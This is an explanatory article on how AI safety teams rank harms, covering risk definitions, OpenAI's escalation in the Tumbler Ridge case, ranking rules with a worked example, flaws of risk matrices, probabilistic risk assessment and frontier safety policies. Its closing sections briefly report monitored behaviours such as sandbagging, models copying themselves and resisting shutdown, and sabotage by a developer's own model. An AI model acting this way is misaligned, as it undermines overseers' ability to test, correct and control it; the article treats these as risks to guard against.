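# How safety teams decide which AI harms to work on first

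## Why do safety teams have to rank harms, and what exactly are they ranking?

Triage of AI harms means deciding which kinds of damage from AI get limited staff, money or time first, and which wait or get none. Companies that build AI models do it, as do online platforms and the charities, research centres and campaign groups that monitor both. None of them can work on everything at once, so they rank harms, some by written rules and others by habit.

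A hypothetical company runs a popular chatbot and has two engineers free for the next three months. Criminals use the chatbot to write scam messages. The company also sells a shopping agent, a version of the chatbot that can spend a customer's money, and the agent sometimes pays forged invoices. The engineers have time to build a filter against the scams or repair the agent, but not both. Choices like this are common, and they are hard to make well without first deciding what to compare.

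### Harm, risk and the words for size

A harm is actual or possible damage to people, property, institutions or rights. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University sorts AI harms by how strong the evidence for them is. A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving Uber was slow to recognise a pedestrian, is an "occurred" harm. A harm is "probable" when a system already in use has a known weakness that could hurt someone. It is "implied" when the evidence is less direct, as in a 2020 study whose diagnostic AI, trained on common X-ray datasets, under-diagnosed some groups of patients. An accidental nuclear launch by an American AI system is "speculative", because no AI system controls the United States' nuclear weapons. A team that puts all of these on one list is comparing counts with estimates, some of which are close to guesses.

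Harms also can't all be measured in the same unit. The Dutch tax authority used a prediction system that wrongly marked thousands of families as welfare fraudsters. Many households fell into debt, which can be measured in money. The system also accused immigrant families disproportionately, a harm that can't be expressed as a sum of money.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be, in *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" in *Risk management* (2018), also called ISO 31000, a general standard for any kind of organisation. The objectives are those of the organisation doing the ranking. ISO does tell organisations to take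 account of their obligations and other people's views, but a team that borrowed only the definition could rank a lawsuit above an injury to a stranger. NIST's definition is safer for ranking AI harms because NIST counts harm to individuals, communities, society and the environment from the start.

Severity is how bad one instance of a harm is for the people it affects, such as the money one customer loses to one forged invoice. Likelihood is the probability that a harm occurs within a stated period. Prevalence is the share of all content, conversations or users in which it occurs. Likelihood and prevalence are easy to confuse. If a service handles 100 million conversations a month and one in a million ends in a forged payment, the prevalence is tiny, but the company should expect about 100 forged payments a month, and the likelihood of at least one is practically 100%.

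Finally, salience is how readily a harm comes to mind, regardless of its size. Scams become salient when a pensioner tells the evening news that she lost her savings to one. A thousand small firms that each overpaid a supplier by $200 probably never make the news, even if their combined losses are larger than hers.

### Why the risk standards expect a ranking

NIST and ISO both treat ranking as a normal part of managing risk. NIST warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can backfire, because some failures will happen anyway and organisations with unrealistic expectations waste scarce resources. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that sets out the framework's tasks, calls for organisations to prioritise the treatment of risks by "impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods". ISO tells organisations to consider their resource constraints and weigh the benefits of each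 treatment against its cost and effort. Their plan should then state the order of treatments.

Two teams can agree on a harm's impact and likelihood and still be right to rank it differently, because the ranking also depends on each team's resources and methods.

NIST declines to say how much risk is acceptable, and ISO has each organisation set its own criteria. (Both texts may change, since NIST is revising its framework and ISO has marked its standard for revision.) But NIST does set one limit on ranking. If severe harm is already occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, it says development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk. The company with the shopping agent could stop too, by switching off payments today. It would lose some sales, but the engineers could then work on the scams.

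NIST also asks organisations to measure the most significant risks first and to document any risks they will not or cannot measure. Without such a record, nobody can later tell a harm the team judged small from one it never looked at.

### Programmes, queues and escalation

People use the word triage for several decisions that have little in common except that resources are scarce. The slowest is choosing which kinds of harm get a programme with its own staff, tools and budget. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a programme against child sexual abuse, and in November 2026 its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* added a detection tool, guidance for developers and support for investigators.

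A reviewer has to decide much more quickly which case to open next. A message that looks like a plan to attack a school should come before a hundred that look like insults. At OpenAI, software flags accounts and conversations, and trained staff then read them in context. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the staff can find a violation, send the case for closer review, or dismiss or "deprioritize" it as low risk.

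Escalation is the decision that a case is serious enough to leave the ordinary process. For example, OpenAI notifies the police when conversations point to an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI gave no baseline, so the figure cannot show whether its threshold is high or low.

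A mass shooting in Canada shows why it helps to keep these decisions apart. On 10 February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's software had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and the company had banned it after a human review but had not told the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means or timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account under the new criteria.

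So the company was already looking for violence, and the case had reached a human reviewer. A larger team or a better-ordered queue would probably have changed nothing about that account, because the outcome turned on where OpenAI had set the bar for escalation. (Detection did fail at another point: the attacker had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the name became public.)

Jeong (2026) points out in a Korean legal column that nobody has yet proved that a call to the police would have prevented the attack, or established who decided against a referral. Plaintiffs in the lawsuits over the shooting allege that the safety team recommended telling the police and that management chose only to ban the account. OpenAI denies that particular executives took part in the decision.

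### Attention, damage and preventable damage

A ranking can also go wrong by measuring the wrong thing. A team could rank harms by how much attention they get, how much damage they do, or how much of that damage the team could prevent, but a high value on one of these measures is weak evidence of a high value on another.

Even experts can rank AI risks differently by concern than by severity. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to judge 24 AI risks by the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise. The experts rated severity only for risks they knew well, but all of them picked the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked 8th by concern and 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that salience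 may explain the gap, since people were choosing among risks outside their own field, or that the experts may have cared about something the severity scale did not capture. A safety team would therefore work on different harms depending on which ranking it followed.

Damage is also hard to judge from records. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports for January to June 2026, all sent to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit. That number counts what the company found and reported, so better detection would raise it even if abuse did not increase.

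Teams most often skip the question of what they could prevent, perhaps because the answer depends on facts about themselves. In the example of the two engineers, the scams might cost victims $10 million a year and the forged invoices might cost customers $1 million. Ranked by damage alone, the scams would come first. But if most scammers would respond to a filter by moving to another chatbot, the filter might prevent only 2% of the losses, or $200,000. Repairing the agent might stop 80% of the forged payments and save $800,000, four times as much as the filter.

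The answer depends on the 2% estimate. If the filter stopped 10% of the scam losses, it would save $1 million and be the better choice. The hardest number to find in this example is how many scammers would move elsewhere, and a ranking made without trying to find it is not very reliable.

The expert study gives a weak real-world example of this. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to estimate the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, first under business as usual and then with "pragmatic" safeguards. The average estimate fell from 18.0% to 11% for the concentration of power in a few hands, and from 16.6% to 7% for reckless competition between developers or states. Reckless competition was rated the smaller danger, but its estimate fell by about ten percentage points, compared with seven for concentration of power.

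That is suggestive but weak evidence. The uncertainty ranges around the two starting figures overlap almost completely, and different experts may have imagined different safeguards. The study's design also cannot separate risks that are easier to reduce from risks that had further to fall, although room to fall is an unlikely explanation here because the lower starting figure fell more. The question was also about what governments and organisations could achieve together, which may be far more than any one team could.

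Time also complicates the comparison. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) bases urgency on the harm already occurring, how fast similar harms can spread and how much time is left to intervene. A modest harm can therefore deserve to be worked on first if most of the chance to prevent it will be gone within a month.

### Who can do what about a harm

How much harm a team can prevent depends a good deal on what kind of organization it works in. An AI developer, meaning a company that trains general-purpose models, can change how a model behaves, add safeguards, delay a release or close an account. No one else can act as early, which is partly why the experts in the Delphi study gave these companies, along with governments and standards bodies, the most responsibility for addressing AI risks.

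Yet NIST notes that an organisation developing an AI system often lacks information about how others may use it. Much of a harm can also lie outside the developer's control. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign built around the website of a supposed Israeli institute, with copied academic work and an index favourable to Russia. OpenAI could ban the ChatGPT accounts and publish its findings, but banning the accounts would not take down the website. The campaign seems to have reached relatively small audiences, so the damage left to prevent may have been slight.

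Trust-and-safety teams, the staff who write and enforce an online service's rules on content and conduct, deal with harm later, after somebody has posted the scam or the fake image. They can remove the material, limit its spread and suspend the account. They cannot retrain another company's model, and they lose track of an offender who moves to a different service. The two groups overlap, because a developer with a public chatbot also needs people to review accounts. The OpenAI reviewers who read the Tumbler Ridge account, for example, were doing trust-and-safety work.

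Civil society groups seldom see a company's internal data, and they depend on others to change its products. They can collect reports from victims, test products from outside, publish what they find and press companies or lawmakers to act. They can also take up harms that no company has a commercial reason to look for. Some are closer to the casework than others; NCMEC, for example, receives companies' reports. In OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint*, NCMEC's head, Michelle DeLaune, wrote of child exploitation that "no single organization, business or sector can address this alone".

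A developer, a messaging platform and a consumer charity may each rank the same chatbot-written scam messages differently. The developer may reasonably rank them low if scammers can switch to another chatbot in an afternoon. The platform has reason to rank them higher because it can block them whichever model wrote them. The charity can't stop the messages, but it may be the first to hear from victims. Even if each ranking is sensible, the scams can go unaddressed if the developer leaves them to the platform while the platform waits for the developer.

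## How should a ranking be worked out in principle?

A team that knows what it could do about each harm still needs a rule for ranking the harms. Four rules cover most of what teams do, whether or not they write a rule down. Between them, the rules use four numbers: how many instances of a harm the team expects in a year (n), how severe one instance is (s), what share of the harm a project would avert (r) and how many staff the project needs (c).

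### Four rules

The simplest rule is to work on the most frequent harm first, which means ranking by n alone. Counts are usually the numbers a team knows best, and the team doesn't have to decide how many insults are as bad as a theft. But the rule gives every victim the same weight, even if one was insulted and another died.

Ranking by severity (s) puts the worst harms first, however rare they are. The best argument for this is that some losses, such as a death, are permanent, whereas a bank can refund a fraud victim. The rule also protects small groups, whose injuries might never add up to a large total. Some civil society groups use a rule of this kind, the human-rights severity test.

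Expected harm is the number of instances multiplied by their severity, or n × s. For an event that would happen at most once, n is its probability. A team that ranks by expected harm won't overlook a common harm because each case is small, or a terrible one because it is rare. Meta's formula for scoring posts awaiting review also combines severity with other estimates.

The first three rules leave out what the team can do. The fourth rule ranks projects by marginal benefit per unit of cost, or (n × s × r) ÷ c. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) similarly defines the best choice in risk management as the one that reduces risk the most within the budget. Marginal benefit is the harm that one more staff member would avert. If a project can only be done by a whole team, the ranking has to use the average harm averted per team member instead.

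Medical research funders have faced the same choice between ranking problems by their size and ranking them by the value of working on them. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, argue that ranking diseases by their total burden helps funders find neglected areas but doesn't show which research to pay for within them.

A rough version of the fourth rule already exists in AI safety. *Expert Survey* (2025), a survey on research priorities in AI reliability and security, multiplied each research area's average score for importance by its average score for tractability, meaning how readily research could make progress. Safety in interactions between several AI systems scored slightly higher on importance than tests of AI's hacking abilities (4.57 against 4.5 out of 5), but the hacking tests had the higher product (19.13 against 17.63) because respondents thought them more tractable.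 Only four to seven people rated each of these areas, so their order means little. The product also leaves out cost, and it doesn't estimate how many people would be spared harm, because the scores only measure how strongly respondents agreed that an area was important or tractable.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A safety team has ten staff and four possible projects, and it must run each project in full or not at all. Severity is measured in arbitrary units, with one case of harassment counting as 1. One of the projects addresses a catastrophe that has a 0.12% chance of happening in a given year, and it would cut that chance by a tenth.

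| Harm | Cases a year | Severity | Expected harm | Staff needed | Share averted | Harm averted | Averted per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 4 | 5% | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| Fraud | 5,000 | 30 | 150,000 | 5 | 10% | 15,000 | 3,000 |
| Self-harm | 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 2 | 30% | 15,000 | 7,500 |
| Catastrophe | 0.0012 | 100 million | 120,000 | 6 | 10% | 12,000 | 2,000 |

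Under each rule, the team goes down its list and funds the next project that still fits.

| Rule | Projects funded | Staff used | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent first | Harassment, fraud | 9 | 20,000 |
| Most severe first | Catastrophe, self-harm | 8 | 27,000 |
| Largest expected harm first | Fraud, harassment | 9 | 20,000 |
| Largest marginal benefit first | Self-harm, fraud | 7 | 30,000 |

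Ranking by expected harm selects the same two projects here as counting cases, though it sounds like a more careful rule. Fraud comes first and takes five staff. The catastrophe project comes second but needs six, more than the team has left, so the team takes on the harassment project instead. Self-harm ranks last, although two people could prevent 30% of it.

The fourth rule does best partly because the last column measures what that rule is designed to achieve. Someone who thinks preventing the worst outcomes matters more than the total would not accept that column as a fair test. With different numbers, all four rules could agree.

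Even the fourth rule is only a shortcut when projects can't be done in part. The best plan leaves three people without a project. An eleventh staff member would let the team add the harassment project and avert 35,000 units of harm instead of 30,000. With only four projects, it's safer to add up the harm averted by every combination the team has enough staff for than to work down the ranked list.

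The estimate for the catastrophe decides the result. At a yearly probability of 0.12%, the project averts 12,000 units, fewer than the fraud project's 15,000. The two are equal at 0.15%. Above that, the team would avert more by pairing self-harm with catastrophe and dropping fraud. (A team that ranks by harm averted per staff member would switch only above 0.18%, because the catastrophe project needs one more person. Between 0.15% and 0.18%, the shortcut gives the worse plan.)

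A 0.12% chance is one in 833, and a 0.15% chance is one in 667. The team's choice depends on the chance of a catastrophe, the number it knows least well, because it can count fraud reports but has no count of catastrophes.

### Why coloured grids can misrank harms

Many organisations avoid this arithmetic by using a risk grid, also called a risk matrix. The rows stand for likelihood, the columns for severity, and each cell has a colour from green (low risk) to red (high risk). Staff can fill in a grid quickly, using words such as "likely" and "serious". *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) describes the growing use of grids in public warnings around the world. It also notes that grids can produce perverse warnings, and proposes a framework to fix this.

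Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a grid can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a grid scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and counts anything above 0.5 as high. A harm is rated high if both scores are high, medium if one is, and low if neither is. Harm A has a severity of 0.6 and a likelihood of 0.15, so it is rated medium, but its expected harm (severity times likelihood) is only 0.09. Harm B has a severity of 0.4 and a likelihood of 0.35, so it is rated low, with an expected harm of 0.14. The team would work on A first, although B's expected harm is over 50% larger.

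Both harms fit a pattern like one Cox used, in which severity and likelihood add up to 0.75, so worse harms are rarer. Every medium risk that fits the pattern has an expected harm below 0.125, and every low risk has an expected harm of 0.125 or more. Using the grid to decide whether a medium risk is worse than a low one would therefore always give the wrong answer, while tossing a coin would be right half the time. Cox calls such a grid "worse than useless". The pattern is realistic, because people work hardest to prevent severe events and so make them rarer.

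The fault comes from the shape of the risk matrix's cells. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that goes through Cox's proofs, draws a curve through all the points with the same expected harm. The curve slopes downwards because likelihood must fall as severity rises to keep their product the same. The cell borders are all horizontal or vertical, so none of them can follow the curve.

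Careful colouring reduces the problem at a price. Cox set three conditions:

- Every red risk is larger than every green one.
- A small rise in likelihood and severity never moves a harm straight from green to red.
- Equal risks get equal colours, at least at the extremes.

Only one way of colouring a three-by-three grid in three colours meets all of them. The bottom row and left column are green, the top right cell is red, and the rest are yellow. The least likely harms are in the bottom row, so they are green however severe they are. The invented catastrophe would therefore be green, despite having the second-largest expected harm of the four.

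Grids also hide differences within a cell. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, an article in the trade magazine JPT, summarises a study by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel of how the oil industry uses grids. If the top category starts at $20 million, a loss just over that amount gets the same score as a $50 billion loss, which is roughly what BP lost from the Macondo oil well blowout. When the researchers moved the category boundaries, the order of the risks often changed. They found no published study showing that grids improve decisions.

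It is less clear how often this matters in practice. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested a grid on 12 infections that patients might catch from donated blood in Canada. Severe infections were much rarer than mild ones, which is the condition Cox warned about, but the grid still separated low from medium risks correctly. It misranked risks only after the researchers added artificial cases that fitted the trend in the data. However, the low category contained risks that differed a thousandfold. The researchers recommend using a grid to inform a decision but not to drive it.

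That seems right for a first discussion of 50 possible harms, when the aim is to find the dozen worth measuring. But the grid is a poor basis for dividing staff, and Cox says its categories can't support that. Stopping at the grid also saves a team little work, because anyone who can place a harm between 1% and 10% likely already has a rough number to multiply.

### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

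It is hard to estimate even roughly how likely a harm is when it has no track record. One way to do it is probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for systems such as nuclear reactors, where they can't wait for enough meltdowns to calculate a rate. They list the smaller failures that would have to happen first, estimate how likely each one is, and combine the estimates.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a procedure for general-purpose AI. Assessors go through a list of the system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, along with the parts of society it could damage. For each item, they write scenarios as chains of events, working forward from the AI system and backward from the damage. They estimate the probability of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened. In a simple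 case, the probability of the harm is the chance that the capability exists, times the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, times the chance that harm follows from the misuse. Assessors must also record their assumptions and evidence.

The invented catastrophe could come from such a chain. If the team puts the three steps at 30%, 4% and 10%, the product is 0.12%. If it raises the middle step to 5%, the product is 0.15%, and the catastrophe ranks equal with fraud. The estimates are still guesses, but the team now knows what to argue about. It can ask people who study criminals how likely misuse is, which is a better question than how likely a disaster is.

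The chain also helps estimate r, the share of harm that a project would avert. A safeguard that halves the chance of misuse halves the product if nothing else changes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) presents a similar method in six steps and argues that such models can reveal the bottlenecks where safeguards help most and the points where experts disagree.

Other things often change too, because people respond to safeguards. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that terrorists, unlike a valve in a reactor, gather information and compare options before they act, so a fixed probability for each step can mislead. The same problem arises when scammers move to another chatbot, so a team should account for how attackers would respond when estimating r.

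Wisakanto and colleagues use likelihood levels instead of exact probabilities. Most levels are bands in which the top is ten times the bottom, which reflects how little anyone knows. The invented catastrophe falls in the band from 0.1% to 1%. Across that band, the project against it would avert anywhere from 10,000 to 100,000 units, so the team can't tell from the band whether to work on fraud first.

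The method also ends in a risk grid, and like other grids it can rank a smaller expected harm above a larger one. A 90% chance of 15 deaths gets risk level 4, while a 2% chance of 25 deaths gets level 5, although the expected number of deaths is 13.5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. When assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the method keeps the highest estimate, and the summary for each group of scenarios shows the worst one, not the sum. These rules make sense for catching serious dangers but less sense for dividing staff, because the team would be comparing a deliberately high figure for catastrophe with an ordinary average for fraud.

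Other models may underestimate the risk. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts, which suggested that many current methods give a lower bound because they cover only some of the ways a disaster could happen. A team should find out whether its figure is likely to be too high or too low before comparing it with a count of fraud reports.

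### When to study a harm before ranking it

Sometimes the best use of staff is to find out more. The value of information is how much a team can expect its decision to improve if it learns something first. ACTA's *Pre trial VOI analyses to guide trial prioritisation and data collection*, a notice for a webinar on clinical trials, expresses this as the probability of making the wrong decision times the loss if that decision is made.

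Suppose the team doubts its figure of 0.12%. It thinks there's an 80% chance that the true probability of catastrophe is 0.05%, and a 20% chance that it's 0.4%. The weighted average is still 0.12%, so without further study the team should still choose fraud. But if the true probability is 0.4%, the catastrophe project would avert 40,000 units, which is 25,000 more than the fraud project. A study that revealed the true probability would therefore be worth 20% of 25,000, or 5,000 units, for each year the decision lasts.

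A study that gave the right answer four times out of five would be worth 2,400 units a year, less than a perfect one, because the team would sometimes switch when it shouldn't. It may still be well worth doing in this case, because the best plan leaves three staff without a project, and if they can do the study, the team gives up nothing else.

A study of how severe harassment is might be worth nothing by comparison. Suppose the team uses a severity of 1 but is sure only that the true figure lies between 0.5 and 2. Even at 2, the harassment project would avert only 10,000 units and still rank below fraud and self-harm, so learning the exact figure couldn't change the plan.

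The most uncertain number isn't always the one to study. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) suggests that people who build AI tests could use risk models to see where a new test would reduce uncertainty the most. That's a good place to start, but a team can skip a study if no plausible result would make it move staff.

Medicine has more experience with value-of-information analysis. Minelli and Baio report that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on what treatments to pay for, had promoted and used it for over a decade. They also warn that the result depends on whose costs the analyst counts. Lost working time matters to society but doesn't affect a health service's budget, so research into it can look urgent or pointless depending on that choice.

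### Can one scale hold every kind of harm?

This multiplication assumes that one self-harm case is as bad as some number of frauds, which many people find false or offensive. ISO's guidance on risk grids, which Vatanpour and colleagues quote, lists the difficulty of comparing different categories of consequence as one of the method's limits.

Putting different kinds of harm on one scale requires someone to decide how much of one equals how much of another. On the scale of Wisakanto and colleagues, the lowest of six severity levels begins at one death, $10 million in damage, or 300 people out of work for at least a year. The scale usually equates one death with $10 million, but the fourth level equates 40,000 deaths with $40 billion, or $1 million per death, before the fifth returns to the usual rate. This may be a mistake, but it puts a $50 billion loss on the same level as a disaster that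 killed 40,000 people, although the loss would equal 5,000 deaths at the usual rate.

The main reply is that a team makes such comparisons even if it doesn't write them down. If it assigns five people to fraud and none to harassment, it has acted as if the fraud they prevent is worse than the harassment they could have prevented. Wall argues that a ranking of risks is meaningless until the decision-maker has said how much each outcome matters. Health economists compare treatments using the quality-adjusted life year, which combines how long people live with how well they live. Minelli and Baio call it "far from perfect" but a convenient common currency.

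Teams also need less agreement than the objection suggests. In the worked example, the plan stays the same as long as one self-harm case is at least 334 times as bad as one case of harassment, so colleagues who would say 500, 1,000 or 10,000 don't need to resolve their disagreement. They do need to resolve disagreements about the severity of fraud, because if it were below 24 instead of 30, the catastrophe project would replace fraud in the plan. Victims are among the people to ask, since a decision-maker who has never lost their savings may not know how bad it is.

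This doesn't help someone who thinks no number of frauds could equal a self-harm case. That person can still rank self-harm first and compare the frauds with one another, but the ranking would be incomplete.

### Rights and red lines

Another objection is that some harms can't be traded off at all. Jackson and colleagues trace this idea through the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable rather than manageable. The European Union's AI Act similarly prohibits certain uses of AI outright. On this view, a company whose product discriminates against some of its users can't excuse the discrimination by pointing to the fraud the product prevented.

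A team can accept this and still use the fourth rule. It first sets aside the staff it needs to meet its absolute duties, then ranks the remaining projects by marginal benefit. Suppose the ten-person team decides that it owes users protection from harassment, regardless of the total harm averted. It assigns four staff to that project. At best, it can then add either fraud or self-harm, averting 20,000 units of harm instead of 30,000. A defender of rights may answer that the additional 10,000 units of harm don't count against a duty. The team would still benefit from knowing the figure, if only because the people who suffer that harm may have rights too.

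The method fails when the duties need more staff than the team has. If all four projects were absolute duties, they would need 17 people, and the team would again have to choose between them. Red lines therefore work better for conduct the team can stop, such as selling a product that breaks the line, than for harms by outsiders that the team can reduce but never end. For those harms, someone has to specify how much risk crosses the line, and Jackson and colleagues note that most existing thresholds for AI are still largely qualitative.

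### What if the probabilities are guesses?

The hardest objection to answer concerns the catastrophe. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that analysts can't list everything advanced AI might do, and that probabilities lose much of their meaning when the list is incomplete. Wall adds that people tend to treat any probability below about 5% as zero. If that's true, few experts could intuitively distinguish 0.12% from 0.15%.

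*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for advanced AI as at an early stage compared with other safety-critical industries. Jackson and colleagues say that nobody can check models of catastrophe against outcomes, because the catastrophes haven't happened, and that small changes in the assumptions can produce very different results.

Wisakanto and colleagues reply that the estimates don't need to be precise. When the possible damage is large enough, a probability far below 1% still gives a large expected harm, and they argue that missing data should make people more cautious. This is a good reason not to ignore catastrophes, but it goes too far as a rule for dividing staff, because anyone could claim more staff by describing a bigger disaster. An invented event a thousand times worse than the one in the example would need a probability of only 0.00015%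 to rank above fraud, and nobody could show that the figure was wrong.

To make this decision, the team only needs to know whether the probability of catastrophe is above or below 0.15%. Leaving the catastrophe off the list amounts to setting its probability at zero, which is also a guess and probably a worse one.

Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank the same safeguard first, and that for ranking, this agreement may matter more than accuracy. In the worked example, estimates of 0.2% and 2% for the catastrophe differ tenfold, but both rank the catastrophe project above fraud. Estimates of 0.1% and 0.2% are much closer together but put different projects first.

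## How do AI developers choose which severe dangers to prepare for in advance?

Large AI developers screen each danger by asking simpler questions than exactly how likely it is. This lets them choose what to prepare for even when nobody can tell a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe from a 0.2% chance. They run regular tests and plan safeguards for dangers that pass the screen, sometimes years before anyone has suffered the harm. The rest are left to another team or not assigned to anyone.

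Developers usually say they will add the safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a specified level of dangerous ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such policies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Five criteria at OpenAI

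OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's plan for AI abilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023 and the second in April 2025, and it was still applying the second in September 2026. It makes a danger a "tracked category", the kind it watches most closely, only if the danger meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can trace a chain of causes from an advanced AI model to severe harm.
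- **Measurable:** Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** At least one plausible scenario ends in severe harm.
- **Net new:** Nobody could have done the same thing, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It says it chose such a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

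OpenAI's criteria are closest to the rule of ranking by severity. The plausibility criterion requires only that a path to the harm exists, so a team can apply it without deciding whether the probability is 0.1% or 0.2%. None of the criteria covers how much of the harm OpenAI could avert or how many staff that would take.

The "net new" criterion does help assess the developer's own contribution. The fixed date matters because if OpenAI compared each model with the one before it, ten small improvements in a row might never count as new. Anthropic similarly uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for one of its thresholds.

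In 2025, three dangers met OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches the High threshold makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI promises to have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. A model that reaches the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented route to severe harm, so it also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

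For biological weapons, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps a novice make a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and complete the whole process without a person. Within the biological and chemical category, OpenAI tests for biological abilities first because it expects biological weapons to do more damage.

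Self-improvement is a less obvious choice because faster research doesn't hurt anyone directly. OpenAI worries that new abilities could appear faster than it can find and control the risks, and it describes the possible consequences as hard to predict. But it can measure how much a model speeds up research. The Critical threshold includes, for example, producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months.

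Tracking this danger seems reasonable, since a company that waited for proof of harm might lose the ability to respond. Still, the chain of events from faster research to thousands of deaths is long and uncertain, and someone who applied the same five criteria more strictly could have excluded the danger. The criteria narrow the debate about what to prepare for, but people still have to judge which dangers meet them.

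### Where a rejected danger goes

OpenAI uses the label "research category" for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet qualify for tracking. It commits to working out how the harm could happen and how to test for it. The five research categories include sandbagging (a model deliberately doing badly on a test) and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown.

Nuclear and radiological weapons are also in this group, although a nuclear weapon could clearly cause severe harm. OpenAI moved them out of its tracked categories in 2025. It said it can't fully study nuclear weapons development on its own because much of the expertise is classified. It also said that anyone trying to build a bomb faces physical obstacles, such as obtaining fissile material. Its models should still refuse dangerous requests about building these weapons, and it plans to consult US national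 security officials about the risk.

Without the research categories, the measurability criterion would let a company ignore a danger because it had no test for it, and the company might then never develop one. Some research categories also affect how OpenAI treats the tracked ones. For example, if a model reaches High in cyberattacks and can also carry out a long attack without a person directing it, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against both malicious users and the model itself.

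Persuasion had been a tracked category in the framework's first version, but OpenAI removed it altogether in April 2025 instead of making it a research category. OpenAI said that persuasion risks didn't fit its criteria, in particular its definition of severe harm, and that many of them needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level", such as laws on labelling AI-made content.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes three measures that would replace tracking. The Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models behave, would cover some of the risk. OpenAI would also restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and it would keep investigating misuse, including covert influence operations. Its later work against the Russian influence campaign was one such investigation.

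Persuasion fits the criteria badly. Suppose a campaign uses a chatbot to swing a national election. The harm is plausible, and cheap, personal conversations with millions of voters might well count as net new, although propaganda is ancient. But researchers can find in an experiment that a model changes people's minds and still not know how many votes it would change. A stolen election might kill nobody and have no agreed cost in dollars. Voters also change their minds gradually, though the country may be unable to undo the result.

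Persuasion is hard to classify as a severe danger partly because OpenAI's definition of severe harm counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. It could qualify under a definition that also counted damage to institutions, even with the same evidence about what models can do.

### Where Anthropic and Google draw the line

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) starts from a description of the worst outcomes. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, for dangers such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and deliberately doesn't tie it to a legal definition. The description includes no death toll or dollar figure, but it sounds like a higher threshold than OpenAI's.

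The version in force from July 2026 has thresholds for four abilities:

- A model can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use known chemical or biological weapons.
- A model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.
- A widely trusted model with access to sensitive systems could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely.
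- A model can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, in AI or in other fields where fast progress could upset the global balance of power.

Anthropic has a threshold for sabotage by its own models, while OpenAI's closest equivalents are research categories. But Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, which are one of the three dangers OpenAI tracks.

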